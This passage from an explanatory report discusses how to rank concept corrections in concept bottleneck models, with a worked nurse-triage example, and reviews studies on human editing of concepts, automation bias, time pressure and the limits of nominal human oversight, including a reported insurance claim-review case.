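Written out, the expected change is

$$(1-q_j)\,D(\hat y_{j=0}\,\|\,\hat y) + q_j\,D(\hat y_{j=1}\,\|\,\hat y),$$

where $\hat y$ is the current prediction, $\hat y_{j=1}$ is the prediction with concept $j$ set to 1, and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

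The table applies these rules to the message from the patient with pressure behind her breastbone, in the version where she also gets out of breath on the stairs. The message contains all four concepts, but the detector has missed the chest pain and the breathlessness.

| Rule | Chest pain | Breathlessness | Began today | Refill | Checked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty (distance from 0.5, lowest first) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Breathlessness or refill |
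| Contribution | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | Refill |
| Expected change | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.035 | Chest pain |
| Expected decrease in uncertainty | 0.016 | 0.009 | −0.002 | 0.009 | Chest pain |
| Actual error | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Chest pain |

Ranking by contribution puts chest pain last, because a concept that the detector has missed has a value near zero and contributes almost nothing to the score. Contribution is therefore a bad guide to omissions, even though an interface that lists the "main reasons" for a prediction would naturally rank concepts this way.

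No rule was best in every test. On photographs of skin conditions, with 22 concepts and a benign or malignant label, expected change did best, but it beat a random order by less than it had on the birds. Expected decrease in uncertainty did worse than a random order on the birds when Shin and colleagues trained the readout on the detector's estimates instead of true values. A developer therefore has to compare the rules on the clinic's own messages, with the readout the clinic will use.

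The bird results also depend on the simplification that all birds of a species look alike. When Shin and colleagues instead kept each photograph's own concept values, correcting concepts at random or by uncertainty did not reduce the error. The same could happen with messages, because patients with the same diagnosis describe different symptoms.

Reviewers also need a way to say that they cannot tell. In bird experiments, people commonly enter 0 for anything not visible in the picture, such as the colour of a hidden wing. When Shin and colleagues tested this on photographs where the detector had already got every concept right, the error rose to more than seven times its starting level. If a message does not say when the symptoms began, the nurse should be able to leave the entry unchanged.

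Time can also be shared between cases. Sharing one budget of corrections across a whole batch of the bird photographs reduced the error more than giving each photograph the same number of corrections. Similarly, a nurse with ten minutes for 60 messages can skip those that no plausible correction would move across the threshold and spend half a minute, rather than ten seconds, on each of those near it.

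### The cost of ranking and the cost of asking

A good ranking takes computing time, which could in principle cancel out the time it saves. Shin and colleagues model this with three quantities: the time $\tau_g$ to run the detector, the time $\tau_f$ to run the readout, and the time $\tau_i$ for a person to fix one concept. With $k$ concepts on the list and $n$ corrections, the total time for the expected-change rule is roughly

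$$T = \tau_g + (2k+2)\,\tau_f + n\,\tau_i,$$

because the readout has to run twice for every concept. The uncertainty rule needs only one run of the readout.

On the bird dataset, the detector took about 19 milliseconds and the readout about 0.03 milliseconds, while the dataset's annotators took about 0.7 seconds per concept. The 226 runs of the readout therefore take about 7 milliseconds, a hundredth of the time for one human answer, so the best rule is the one that needs the fewest answers. But if the readout were a language model that took one second per run, ranking 30 concepts by expected change would take 62 runs, or about a minute unless they ran in parallel, and the uncertainty rule would be the better choice.

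A single figure for $\tau_i$ hides the differences between concepts. When Shin and colleagues allowed for these differences, they noticed that the expected-change rule tended to select slow concepts first. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, include the cost in the ranking. Their score is

$$\alpha\,U_j + \beta\,I_j - \gamma\,t_j,$$

where $U_j$ is the detector's uncertainty about the concept, $I_j$ is the concept's expected influence on the label, and $t_j$ is the cost of asking. They tune the three weights on a separate set of labelled cases. After each answer, the program updates the prediction and computes the scores again, and it stops when the next question would exceed the budget. Because the method relies on the detector's probabilities, they first calibrate them, which means adjusting them so that concepts given 0.2 are present about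 20 percent of the time.

Checks can also be ranked by the expertise they require. Chauhan and colleagues note that a layperson can spot a pacemaker or other device on a chest X-ray, while an enlarged heart takes a nurse or physician, and some findings take a radiologist. A clinic could likewise let a receptionist confirm refill requests and save the nurse's time for symptoms. With five questions per case, Chauhan and colleagues' method improved accuracy by 5 to 10 percent over competing methods on bird images, chest X-rays and knee X-rays. The answers to those questions were again correct values copied from the datasets.

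Their measure of influence does not suit simple readouts well. It averages the label probabilities that would follow from each possible answer, then compares that average with the current probability, so possible rises and falls partly cancel. They would cancel completely if the measure were applied to the score of a weighted sum. Averaging the sizes of the individual changes avoids this.

### Ten seconds for one message

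For a weighted sum, the calculation is short. The true value of a concept is 1 with probability $q_j$, in which case the score moves by $|w_j|(1-q_j)$. It is 0 with probability $1-q_j$, in which case the score moves by $|w_j|q_j$. The expected size of the change is therefore

$$2\,q_j(1-q_j)\,|w_j|,$$

and dividing this by $t_j$ gives the expected change per second.

Suppose the nurse has 10 seconds. She needs 5 seconds to check for chest pain, 5 for breathlessness and 3 for the refill request. She needs 15 to check whether the symptoms began today, because she has to compare "since breakfast" with the time the patient sent the message. The last column shows what the score would be if the detector were wrong about that concept alone. The current score is −1.6, and a message becomes urgent at 0.

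| Concept | Seconds | Expected change | Change per second | Score if this answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports chest pain | 5 | 0.36 | 0.072 | 0.2 |
| Reports breathlessness | 5 | 0.48 | 0.096 | −0.4 |
| Symptoms began today | 15 | 0.18 | 0.012 | −2.5 |
| Requests a refill | 3 | 0.48 | 0.160 | −0.4 |

The refill request ranks first by change per second, and breathlessness ranks second. The nurse confirms the request and corrects the value for breathlessness, which takes 8 seconds in total. The score is now −0.7 and the probability of urgency is 0.33, so the message stays in the routine queue. The two seconds left are not enough to check for chest pain.

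Using the last column gives a different order. Chest pain is the only concept for which a single error could change the message's queue, so the nurse checks it first. She finds the error in 5 seconds, and the message becomes urgent with a score of 0.2. The first ranking did worse because it was based on any change in the score, including changes that leave the message in the same queue.

Whether she should go on depends on what she would check next. Confirming the refill request would lower the score to −0.1 and send the message back, which is an example of the harm partial corrections can do. Correcting the breathlessness would raise the score to 1.4. Even if she then found that the symptoms had not begun today and that the refill request was certain, the score would be 0.2, so she could stop after ten seconds knowing that no further correction would change the queue. With a weighted sum,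 the software can do this calculation after every answer and show her when no further correction can change the label. A clinic that fears missed emergencies much more than false alarms could use a simpler rule and let her stop as soon as a message becomes urgent.

Looking for single errors that would change the decision has drawbacks too. If the weight on chest pain were 1.5 instead of 2.0, no single correction would make this message urgent, but correcting chest pain and breathlessness together would, so the software would have to try pairs as well. The method also leads to many fruitless checks. If the detector's probability of 0.1 is accurate, nine out of ten patients whose messages get these values have no chest pain. The nurse would spend a little over eight minutes checking 100 such messages to find about ten patients who do. A clinic may well think that worthwhile, but it should work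 out how much time the checks would take before deciding.

An uncertainty ranking is most likely to fail when the detector is confident and wrong. If the detector had given chest pain a probability of 0.01, the expected change per second for that concept would fall to 0.008, putting it last in the table. Yet the error would be more serious, and correcting it would still change the message's classification to urgent. In the extreme case, a language model returns only ones and zeros, so $2q(1-q)$ is zero for every concept and they all tie in the ranking.

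The clinic can replace the missing probabilities with error rates from its hand-labelled test set. If the detector marks chest pain as absent in 200 test messages and nurses find it in ten of them, the software can use 0.05 as the probability of chest pain in every message marked "absent". This stops the software from treating the detector as certain, though it doesn't show which messages are marked wrongly. Even probabilities produced by the detector itself are a poor guide if the detector is weak. In Shin and colleagues' experiments with synthetic data, the uncertainty rule lost its advantage over the other rules when the input was extremely noisy, probably because the detector's uncertainty then had little to do with its mistakes.

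For a short message, ordinary reading may still be better, since the nurse could read 40 words in her ten seconds and choose the queue herself. Ranking becomes useful with a six-page discharge letter or a case file.

### Checking concepts in combination

All the rules so far treat concepts one at a time. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, rank small combinations instead, and theirs is one of the few experiments on choosing corrections that uses text. They start with a trained readout, which may be a complex network, and build a simpler copy of it:

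1. They convert every concept value to a yes or no.
2. They fit a collection of small decision trees that together reproduce the original readout's outputs. Each tree asks at most three questions in a row, such as whether the review praises the service and, if so, whether it mentions noise. The prediction is the sum of the trees' outputs.
3. For a new text, they follow its path through each tree and rank the paths. With several possible labels, a path ranks high if its contribution differs strongly between them. With a numerical rating, it ranks high if its contribution is large.
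4. A person checks the concepts on the top path, up to three at once, and then moves to the next path.

Shen and colleagues tested this on news articles sorted into four topics and restaurant reviews rated from 1 to 5. They used GPT-4 to propose and measure the concepts, following Ludan and colleagues' method. Each dataset had 1,500 training texts and 250 test texts.

The copy lost little accuracy on text. It scored 88.8 percent on news, against 89.6 for the original network, and explained 87.1 percent of the variation in review ratings, against 86.8 for the original. The loss was larger on the birds, where accuracy fell from 79.8 to 75.9 percent. Both text copies did better than a plain weighted sum, which scored 84.8 percent on news and explained 76.1 percent of the variation in ratings. The copies had 50 trees and 154 rules, too many for anyone to read in full, but a reviewer only has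 to look at one path at a time.

Neither text dataset had human labels for these concepts, so three doctoral students in statistics or computer science labelled a small set of texts that the classifier had misclassified. The researchers then counted how many rounds of corrections each ranking needed before the prediction became correct. They applied the corrections to the weighted sum and used the trees only for the ranking. A clinic could therefore adopt the ranking and keep a readout it already trusts.

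The tree ranking needed fewer rounds than the others and left fewer texts uncorrected. The other rankings also failed on every text it failed on. Ranking by weight times concept value did worse than a random order. This ranking is nearly the same as the contribution rule, which put chest pain last in the clinic's message, so both may do badly for the same reason.

In one restaurant review, the customer praised the food, the service and the staff but added that they "just could have turned down the volume of the music a little". The correct rating was 4, but the weighted sum predicted 5 because it gave too much weight to "customer expectations", a concept the review did not mention. The tree ranking put that concept, "overall satisfaction" and "service quality" first, and one round of corrections produced the right rating. None of the other rankings led to the right rating. A person looked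 at three concepts in that round, so it should not be compared directly with the single checks in the clinic example.

This is encouraging evidence that the order of checking matters for text as well as images, but the test was easy. It included only texts that the classifier had got wrong, so it could not measure how often the same checks would make a correct prediction wrong. The students also had no time limit. The next step for a clinic would be to repeat the test on a random sample of messages and record how many seconds each check takes.

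### Needing fewer checks

Another way to save time is to shorten the list. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, arrange concepts in nested sets, like Russian dolls, so that one classifier can work with the first 8, the first 16 or all of them. They build the order one concept at a time. The next concept is the one with the highest value of

$$I(c_j;y) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S} I(c_j;c_i),$$

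where $S$ is the set already chosen and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term favours concepts that say a lot about the label. The second penalises those that repeat earlier ones, so "mentions discomfort in the chest" would come long after "reports chest pain". Each set has its own weighted sum.

How far a list of concepts can be shortened without losing much accuracy evidently depends on the task. On the bird dataset, accuracy was 40.9 percent with the first eight concepts, 71.8 percent with the first 32, and 73.2 percent with all 112. On another image dataset, which has 256 concepts, accuracy was just 35.4 percent with the first 32 and passed 90 percent only with the first 128.

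The separate readouts also made corrections more effective. After the first 16 concepts were corrected, the readout trained on those 16 alone was right 88.7 percent of the time, while the readout for all 112 was right 83.0 percent of the time. The larger one combined 16 true values with 96 estimates, a mixture that was rare in its training data. A clinic could likewise switch to a readout for four concepts once the nurse has checked those four.

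Chen and colleagues also claim that, with their design, the expected number of checks grows with the logarithm of the list's length instead of in proportion to it. Their proof requires the probability of needing the next set to shrink each time by at least the factor by which the sets grow, so if the sets double in size, the probability must at least halve. The rate they fitted to the bird data is 0.96, a reduction of only 4 percent. If that rate applies from one set to the next, their theorem implies that the expected number of checks grows roughly as the number of concepts to the power 0.95, which is almost in proportion.

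A second concern, specific to clinics, is that this order would put rare but important symptoms near the end of the list. The order is the same for every message and is based on averages, which rare concepts barely affect. A symptom that appears in one message in 500 can provide at most about 0.02 bits of information about the label, even if it is decisive for the patients who have it. The developer should move such symptoms forward by hand.

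Checking one concept can also reduce the number of others that a person needs to check. In *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Singhi, Kim and colleagues train a small network to update the remaining concepts whenever a person corrects one. If someone confirms that a bird has a white belly, the network raises the probability of white wings. It never overwrites a value that a person entered. On bird images, the classifier reached 93.9 percent accuracy after about 16 corrections with this method and about 24 without it. On photographs of animals, it needed 12 corrections instead of 19 to reach 98 percent. The gain was small on celebrity portraits, which had only eight concepts and unreliable concept labels.

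In the clinic, correcting chest pain might raise the probability of breathlessness from 0.2 to 0.5, because the two often occur together. That would add 0.45 to the score on top of the 1.8 from the correction itself. The change makes the estimate more accurate for the patient who gets out of breath on the stairs, but if a patient has written that her breathing is fine, it introduces an error that nobody entered and that contradicts her message. A wrong correction would spread to related concepts in the same way. The nurse also can no longer predict the effect of an edit from the concept's weight alone, so the interface should at least mark every value that moved because of her change.

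### Letting the system decide who answers

The ranking methods above assume that the person's answer is right. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, drop this assumption and train the classifier to decide, for each concept and for the label, whether to answer itself or pass the question to a person. This is called deferral. A mistake by the classifier costs 1. Asking a person costs $\lambda$, plus 1 if the person is wrong. It is therefore worth asking only if

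$$e_M > \lambda + e_H,$$

where $e_M$ is the probability that the classifier is wrong and $e_H$ the probability that the person is.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.05. If the detector has a 20 percent chance of being wrong about breathlessness and the nurse has a 10 percent chance, the system should ask her, because 0.20 is more than 0.10 + 0.05. If both have a 10 percent chance of being wrong about when the symptoms began, the system should keep its own answer.

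The penalty $\lambda$ strongly affects how much work the system leaves to people. On synthetic data with an infallible expert, the system passed every label to the expert when $\lambda$ was below 0.05 and decided about 83 percent of them itself when $\lambda$ was 0.15. A clinic would have to set $\lambda$ with its staffing in mind.

Deferral helped most when the concept list was incomplete. One test used 10,000 small photographs and 16 concepts that were not enough to distinguish a deer from a cat. With no penalty for deferring, accuracy reached 98.4 percent, although the classifier still chose 82 percent of the labels itself. Accuracy was about 91 percent when the system could defer only on concepts and 92 percent when it could defer only on labels. With a penalty of 0.5, the system rarely deferred, and accuracy fell to 82.9 percent. These results support letting nurses override the label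 directly as well as edit the concepts.

In the bird experiment, Pugnana and colleagues used concept answers that reflected how unsure the original annotators had been. With these fallible answers, passing concepts to people brought no advantage over passing on labels alone, though it could still help in individual cases. For one photograph of a sparrow half hidden by grass, the system asked about five of the 112 concepts, and the answers led to the right species even though some were wrong.

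To learn where nurses go wrong, the method needs training messages that show both the true concept values and the nurses' own answers. It learns the error rates of those nurses under those conditions, and a new colleague or a busier shift would change them. The formula also counts every wrong concept equally, so a mistake about a refill request weighs as much as one about chest pain. A developer could multiply each mistake by the concept's weight, but would then have to test the result again, because Pugnana and colleagues' guarantees cover only the version they analysed.

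### Reusing corrections

A correction normally helps one patient and is then logged but not used again. If another patient writes about "heavy pressure" the next day, the detector will miss it again. The clinic could store each corrected message and compare new messages with it. When a new message is close in meaning and the detector has given it the same value that the nurse changed before, the interface can put that entry first and show her the earlier correction and the relevant phrase. This would especially help with confident errors, because it relies on past mistakes rather than the detector's uncertainty.

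The suggestion should still need her approval. "The heavy pressure has gone" is close in meaning to the original complaint, so an automatic correction would wrongly mark chest pain as present. If the stored correction was a mistake, applying it automatically would repeat that mistake in every similar message.

When reviewers keep making the same correction, it makes more sense to retrain the detector. Pugnana and colleagues mention earlier work by Steinmann and others that used corrections as labels for further training. A clinic that does the same has to account for how its log was collected. The nurse checked only the entries that the ranking showed her, so the log may contain hundreds of answers about chest pain and almost none about when symptoms began. The entries she left unchanged include both values she confirmed and values she never looked at, and only the confirmed values can serve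 as training labels. The interface therefore has to record every check, including those that changed nothing.

Those records also show what share of checks led to a change, which is a fairer measure of trouble than the number of changes. Forty changes in 50 checks suggest that the detector fails on some common phrase, while 40 in 2,000 may be ordinary error. If nurses change the same kind of entry in both directions, the clinic should clarify the definition before retraining the detector.

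Retraining can also create new errors. A detector trained on many examples of "heavy pressure" labelled as chest pain may start to find chest pain in every request for blood pressure tablets. Before the clinic uses the new version, a second nurse should confirm the labels, and the test set should include messages that use "pressure" in other senses. The clinic also needs somebody to check every concept in a small random sample of messages, regardless of the ranking. Otherwise, errors in concepts that are never ranked high enough to be checked will be missing from the training data too.

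## How people use concepts they can correct

Ranking rules and correction curves matter only if people check the entries and correct the ones that are wrong. In the experiments that tested this, between a third and just over half of the people who could edit concepts never did.

### Fraudulent emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran the largest of these experiments. They recruited 952 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept 705 after excluding those who failed attention checks or repeatedly left the study page. Of these 705, 363 judged whether emails were fraudulent or legitimate, and 342 decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person classified ten items with one of four levels of support:

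- no support
- the classifier's label
- the label and six concepts, which the participant could not change
- the label and six concepts that the participant could switch on or off, with the label updating at once

The email concepts included "problem alert", "attachment interaction" and "reply request". The readout was a weighted sum. For every participant, the researchers chose eight items that the classifier got right and two that it got wrong, so the classifier alone would have scored 80 percent. The table gives the participants' accuracy in percent.

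| Items | No support | Label only | Fixed concepts | Editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76 | 81 | 83 | 83 |
| Birds | 73 | 79 | 82 | 83 |
| Birds, classifier right | 74 | 85 | 90 | 89 |

On emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, but the three did not differ significantly from each other. On birds, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the unaided group, and neither did significantly better than the group that saw only the label. Seeing concepts added two to four points over seeing only the label, a difference that could be due to chance.

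The two items that the classifier got wrong matter most for oversight. On those emails, people who saw only the label were right 55 percent of the time, and people who saw fixed concepts were right 68 percent of the time. Fixed concepts did help, but they only brought people back to about the level of the unaided group. There was no such benefit in the bird task. The published averages imply that on the photographs the classifier got wrong, accuracy was roughly 70 percent without support, 55 percent with the label, 50 percent with fixed concepts and 60 percent with editable concepts. None of these differences was significant, but they give no reason to think that merely displaying concepts protects people from a wrong label.

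### What people changed

Participants changed 22 percent of the email concepts that the detector had got wrong and 33 percent of the bird concepts it had got wrong. They had no time limit, only six concepts to check and a chance of a £5 bonus for accuracy. A nurse with 30 concepts to check and a full inbox would probably find a smaller share of the errors.

They also changed 9 percent of the correct values on emails and 5 percent on birds. Because most email concepts were already right, the averages imply that well over half of all changes to emails altered a correct value, compared with about a fifth on birds. Not all of these changes were mistakes. The researchers had invited people in the instructions to try out changes, and the email concepts were so vague that two of the researchers, labelling the emails separately, agreed on only 74 percent of the values.

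On birds, people's answers were 88 percent accurate on items where they changed at least one concept and 79 percent accurate on the rest. On emails there was no such difference. Bogani and colleagues attribute this to the vagueness of the email concepts and to people's confidence in judging emails for themselves. A simpler explanation may be that even perfect corrections to the email concepts could barely improve the classifier. Across the full test set, its accuracy was 92.3 percent with its own concept values and 93 percent with the dataset's values, while the bird classifier's accuracy rose from 81.4 to 100 percent. A correction curve drawn before the experiment would have shown this difference, so a clinic has good reason to draw one before it trains nurses.

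About a third of the participants who could edit concepts never did (31 of 87 on emails and 30 of 86 on birds). When the researchers left these people out, accuracy on birds rose to 86 percent, significantly higher than in the label-only group. But people who choose to edit may be more careful anyway, and the researchers removed the less engaged participants from only one of the groups they compared.

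Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this self-selection but doubt that it explains everything, because leaving out the non-editors made no comparable difference on emails. Their tables weaken this argument a little. Without the non-editors, the odds of a right answer relative to unaided participants rose from 1.65 to 2.04 on emails, a smaller rise than the one from 1.98 to 2.69 on birds. To settle the matter, researchers would have to require some randomly chosen participants to check a concept before they answer.

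Wrong concepts can also lead people to reject a correct label. In an exploratory analysis of the bird data, people who could not edit the concepts became less likely to accept a correct label as the number of visible concept errors grew. This did not happen among people who could edit them, perhaps because they could correct an error and see that the label stayed the same.

The experiment has two further weaknesses. Many people in the unaided bird group failed the attention checks and were excluded, so those who remained may have been unusually attentive, which would make the support look less useful than it was. The researchers also did not report how long people took per item, so the experiment cannot show whether any gain from concepts is worth the time it takes.

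### Dermatologists and card players

In an earlier study, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2026) tested editable concepts with twelve dermatology doctors, consultants and trainees. Each participant judged whether each of ten photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless growth called seborrhoeic keratosis. They could edit 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", using sliders that ran from absent to present. The classifier was right on seven of the ten photographs.

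Seven of the twelve specialists changed concept values. They made 93 changes in all, but only 14 of those changed the classifier's label. The changes mostly made the concept values more accurate, but not the label. The specialists seem to have corrected features that mattered to them but had little weight in the readout. Specialists who made changes were right 78.6 percent of the time, compared with 78.0 percent for those who made none.

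When the specialists left the concepts alone, they agreed with the classifier on 82 percent of photographs, which was more often than was warranted. When they edited the concepts, they agreed with its original label 66 percent of the time. Furby and colleagues conclude that editing helps people trust the classifier to the right degree. But the doubt could just as well come first, since a doctor who already doubts the label has more reason to edit the concepts. With twelve participants and no group working without support, the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

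In a companion experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a classifier that was right on either 98.9 or 81.3 percent of its test hands. Seeing the classifier's concepts raised the share of best moves from 84.6 to 91.0 percent with the better classifier and from 78.1 to 81.4 percent with the weaker one. Letting players edit the concepts did not significantly improve their play further, and only 23 of the 52 who could edit did so. Each group had only 13 players, and they edited with sliders, which are an odd way to record a yes-or-no fact such as whether the dealer's card is a ten.

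Encouragingly, as the players got used to the classifier, they stopped changing concepts that were right but kept making about two changes on hands where a concept was wrong. Much of their early activity was exploration, and they later reversed 60 of their 243 changes. A clinic's software should record trial changes separately from corrections. Otherwise, a nurse who changes "reports chest pain" just to see the effect would leave a false entry in the log.

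### Advice under time pressure

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) added time pressure, which none of the participants above faced, in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. They asked 316 people without medical training to choose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to the symptoms. Some worked alone, some saw the software's advice before answering, some saw it only after giving a first answer, and others got a random mixture. The software recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 percent, and a wrong one 20 percent. Half the participants worked with a timer and a recommended time of 60 seconds per alien.

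Each pair of figures in the table shows the result without the timer, then with it. The score counts an inferior medicine as half right, and the software alone scored 70 percent. Overreliance is the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that people followed.

| Support | Seconds per case | Score, percent | Overreliance, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86, 44 | 66, 51 | – |
| Advice first | 76, 41 | 77, 74 | 41, 59 |
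| Advice after a first answer | 79, 55 | 79, 76 | 36, 44 |

The timer made people who saw the advice first follow bad recommendations much more often, but their score hardly fell, and they still did better than both the software and the people working alone. If all errors are equally serious, the faster procedure is worth the small drop in score. A clinic has less reason to accept it, because the bad recommendations that people follow may include one that misses a heart attack.

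In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues split participants by how readily they followed bad advice. On hard cases under the timer, the more reliant half scored 55 percent when they saw the advice first and 70 percent when they had to answer before seeing it. The less reliant half gained nothing from answering first. Reliance in the first ten minutes also predicted reliance in the last ten, but standard personality questions predicted it poorly. A clinic could therefore learn more about how much its nurses rely on advice by watching them handle test cases than by asking them personality questions.

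A preliminary experiment with 159 people switched the timer on and off. Participants who had worked with the timer kept much of their speed after it was removed. A nurse who has spent the morning clearing a backlog may likewise keep skimming messages on a quiet afternoon.

### Whether explanations help or slow people down

The advice to the alien doctors always came with a short explanation, so the effect of the explanation cannot be isolated in that experiment. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compares predictions alone with predictions that a language model had explained. The explanations made people follow the predictions more often, but much of the increase came from following wrong predictions, and overall accuracy did not meaningfully change. The most persuasive explanations also slowed people down considerably. Slower decisions that are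 no more accurate would be especially harmful under time pressure, so developers should be wary of adding a fluent paragraph that argues for the label. A concept list at least gives a nurse separate claims to check against the message.

More time does not always help either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who thought for longer were better at sticking to their own answer when the software was wrong, but they also rejected more correct advice. Participants who had more to lose deferred to wrong advice more often, although this was only a trend. Reminding nurses that lives are at stake may therefore not make them more sceptical of the software's advice.

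Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of a display like a concept list in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*. They gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other trauma staff twelve simulated cases of injured children, with limited time to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. For some cases, a screen collected the important findings and marked abnormal vital signs. For others, it also recommended a treatment at the end, and a quarter of those recommendations were wrong. The researchers controlled the output themselves instead of using a working model.

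Showing people findings and recommendations together raised the odds of a right decision by 80 percent compared with no support. Showing the findings alone raised them by 26 percent, which was not statistically significant. Neither display made people slower. The experiment gives no clear evidence that readable findings are enough on their own, but it does not show that they are useless, because the two displays did not differ significantly.

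The clinicians often made up their minds before the software had finished. In about half of decisions, they chose a first answer before hearing the results of the physical examination, and they later changed only 11 percent of their answers. In about a third of the decisions that came with a recommendation, they had moved on before it appeared. Software delay matters less in a clinic's inbox, where the classifier can finish before the nurse opens the message. But these results suggest that a nurse may already have chosen a queue after reading the first line, and that a concept list below the message will often come too late.

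### How often experts give up a right answer

Automation bias is hard to measure because a person who agrees with wrong software might have made the same mistake alone. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Stuck on Suggestions* by testing the same people twice. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images, first unaided and then, at least two weeks later, with an estimate from an AI system. In each round, the experts did half the images under time pressure. The researchers counted a case as automation bias if an expert had been right unaided but then accepted a wrong estimate from the AI.

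Automation bias occurred in about 7 percent of cases, within the range of 6 to 11 percent that earlier research found in other medical fields. The experts still did better overall with the software than without it. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, because the experts moved further towards the software's number.

An error in a yes-or-no decision, such as urgent or routine, cannot become larger in this way, so the result is only weak evidence of how haste would affect a nurse. Rosbach and colleagues point out that earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people rely more or less on automation. They also found that more experienced and more self-assured experts relied less on the advice. That fits the worry of a surgical trainee in the trauma experiment, who said they might be afraid to go against the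 software in a real emergency.

None of these experiments tested judges, lawyers or court staff. A court clerk usually has more time than a trauma surgeon but much more to read, so the rates may not apply to courts.

### The dispute over human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on a person to supervise an algorithm. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask, since they overlook errors, follow bad advice and override good advice. He also argues that the policies do harm by making flawed systems look safe enough to use and by shifting blame for errors from the organisation that bought the system to the clerk or nurse who was supposed to catch them.

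Green would keep human review but shift the burden of proof to agencies. Under his proposal, an agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide experimental evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would be able to examine that case before the agency adopts the system.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) propose four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs enough power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, enough control over their own behaviour to act on it, and intentions that fit the role. A nurse might meet the first two conditions but fail the third because she is at the end of a twelve-hour shift, or the fourth because her manager rewards her for clearing the queue.

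Editable concepts help with the first two conditions but not with the others. Green's argument is therefore a serious one for anyone who deploys a concept-based classifier, because the concept list makes oversight look more thorough than an ordinary approve button does. A hospital could point to 30 readable, editable concepts even if nobody had edited one in months.

The experiments do not support the strongest form of Green's first claim. People with advice often did better than people or software alone, and participants changed wrong concepts several times as often as right ones. But they missed most of the wrong concepts under easy conditions. That is a strong reason to accept Green's demand for evidence, and the four conditions are a useful list of what the evidence should cover.

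### Cigna's claim reviews

A case from American health insurance shows that people with a formal right to review a system's output may barely use it. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported in March 2023 that the insurer Cigna used software to check claims for payment. The software compared each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it acceptable, and flagged any mismatch. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, according to ProPublica. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

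At an ordinary reading speed, a person can read about five words in 1.2 seconds. At that average, doctors would have spent 100 hours in total on the two months of denials. An average over batches doesn't show how long anyone looked at a particular claim, but this one is short enough to rule out a real review of most of them.

Cigna disputed the report, saying that the process speeds up payment for routine tests and denies nobody care because it takes place after treatment. Patients sued in federal court in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others go ahead. At that stage a court decides only whether the claims are plausible, so the ruling did not establish how the doctors had worked.

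The software was not a concept-based classifier, but its logic was at least as easy to read, since a mismatch between a test and a diagnosis can be stated in one line. The doctors had the training to judge that logic and the authority to reject it. According to ProPublica, they didn't have time to look and had no reason to make time, so a more interpretable system would not have helped.

### Interface, staffing and workload

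A clinic first has to decide how many messages its nurses can properly review. Suppose 300 arrive each day, and a nurse needs 25 seconds to read a typical one, 10 to check two concepts, and 10 to choose a queue and record it. Reviewing all of them takes 3.75 hours. If the clinic has only one hour of nursing time for this, each message gets 12 seconds, and nurses will review most messages in name only from the first day.

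In the same hour, the nurse could review 80 messages properly. The clinic might give her the ones closest to the threshold, plus a small random sample, and treat the other 220 as automated decisions, with any legal duties that follow. This is less reassuring than having a nurse approve everything, but it describes what actually happens. The clinic would also have to be sure the classifier is safe enough to sort those 220 alone. If it isn't, the clinic needs more nurses or should not use the system.

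A few features of the interface follow fairly directly from the experiments:

- On difficult messages, the software should ask the nurse about the most important concept before it reveals its own value or the label. "Does this patient report chest pain?" takes a few seconds to answer and gives the clinic an independent check on the detector. On easy messages the delay is probably not worth it.
- The concept to check should appear beside the passage it came from, at the top of the message, because people decide early.
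- Every concept needs a button to confirm it as well as one to change it, so that the log includes checks that changed nothing. The email and bird experiment had no such button.
- The screen should show no argument for the label beyond the concepts and their weights.

Staffing matters as much as the design of the screen. Nurses who tend to follow wrong advice could get the question-first version more often, and less experienced staff should be able to ask a colleague without falling behind. Managers should not set targets for messages per hour, and should make clear that nobody will get in trouble for overriding the software in good faith. Several clinicians in the trauma experiment worried about the legal consequences of ignoring a recommendation.

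### Signs that review has become nominal

A clinic can detect nominal review from its own records if it uses more than one measure. The **correction rate** is the easiest to collect, but it means little without an estimate of how many errors there were to find. Suppose a second nurse checks a random sample of finished messages and finds that 40 concepts were wrong when the first nurse saw them, and that the first nurse corrected nine. The first nurse caught 22 percent of the errors, about the same share as the participants who judged emails. A high correction rate can also mislead if many of the changes turn right values into wrong ones.

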